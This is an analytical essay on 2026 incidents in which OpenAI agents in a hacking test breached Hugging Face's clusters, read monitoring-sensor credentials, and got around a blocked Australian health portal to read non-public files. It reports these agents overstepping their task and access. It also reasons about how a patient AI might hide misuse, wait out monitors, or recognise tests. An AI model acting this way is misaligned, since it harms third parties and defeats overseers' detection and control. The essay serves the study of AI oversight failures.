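Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that spread through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. The company uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security records, and a combination of these signals exposed the attack. It then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models for this, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it ran an openly available model on its own computers. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that no one was alerted that quickly during the attack.

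OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After the alert on 5 July, responders found evidence that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service. They fixed the flaws they knew about, but the leaders responsible did not realize how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that another internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May. The company accepts that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

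The agents were noisy and people noticed them, but the attack on Hugging Face still went ahead, much as intruders returned to the large Polish plant after its EDR raised an alert. One difficulty was that a hacking test should produce activity that looks like hacking. If an AI misbehaves during its normal work, there may be an equally ordinary explanation for its activity.

The agents might also have been able to interfere with the monitoring, which would help an intruder stay hidden. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

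The Australian case is stronger evidence against the premise that people notice such intrusions. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test when a government health portal blocked its access to some of the information. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent got around the restriction, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The government says the agent did not reach anyone's medical data. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

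OpenAI found the intrusion 54 days after it happened, while looking for actions its models should not have taken. It then waited another 30 days before emailing a public mailbox. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* says the company attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The agent improvised a way past a restriction, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it had planned for months or worked hard to hide. The victim still learned of the intrusion only from OpenAI, so a hurried attempt can go unnoticed, especially if it is small.

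The response to an incident also depends on what people conclude from it. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and says it delayed training runs and strengthened its isolation and monitoring in response. This is some evidence that a visible failure can change a developer's behavior. The attack also exposed credentials and private data at a company that had no part in the test, so even a failed premature attempt could harm bystanders.

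### What accidents reveal about a patient system

Observers describe the agents in these incidents differently. Fortune reports that Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, thought the agent there "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The hacker Valentina Palmiotti, in an article carried by MyJoyOnline, says agents try many things to see what works, which looks haphazard but is effective. Both could be right, but neither description is a good guide to how a hostile AI with long-term plans would behave.

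The agents in the Hugging Face attack had almost no reason to wait. They were trying to finish exercises from a set of 898, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board came from those 198. An agent whose run will soon end cannot save its access for later, so both P and S are close to zero and the timing model predicts that it will act at once. One would expect the noise seen in July from any system in that position, so it does not show how a system would behave if it expected to keep its access for years.

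Strong defenses also did not force the agents to act, since OpenAI had deliberately turned off safeguards it uses in its products and the isolation around the tests had flaws. METR concluded that the agents had a narrow motive and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, which is troubling but different from concealing a long-term goal.

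The known incidents are also a biased sample, because they include only those that somebody found. The Medicare intrusion might still be unknown if OpenAI had not reviewed its records. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging vulnerability by what happens while the stakes are low, since a capable attacker may be saving its access for a more important moment. Their warning is not evidence that a patient AI exists, however, because we would also see no attacks if there were no such AI.

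Developers' responses could add another selection effect that makes the sample less informative over time. If developers train models to stop the misbehavior that monitors catch, the remaining misbehavior will tend to be the kind that monitors miss.

A more direct test would give an AI access that it should not use, and vary how long it expects the access to last and how likely it thinks detection is. If the timing model applied, the AI would misuse short-lived access sooner and closely watched access later. Making the situation convincing would be difficult. The ExploitGym agents spent much of their effort working out how the test would judge them, and a patient system that recognized a test would have strong reason to leave the access alone.
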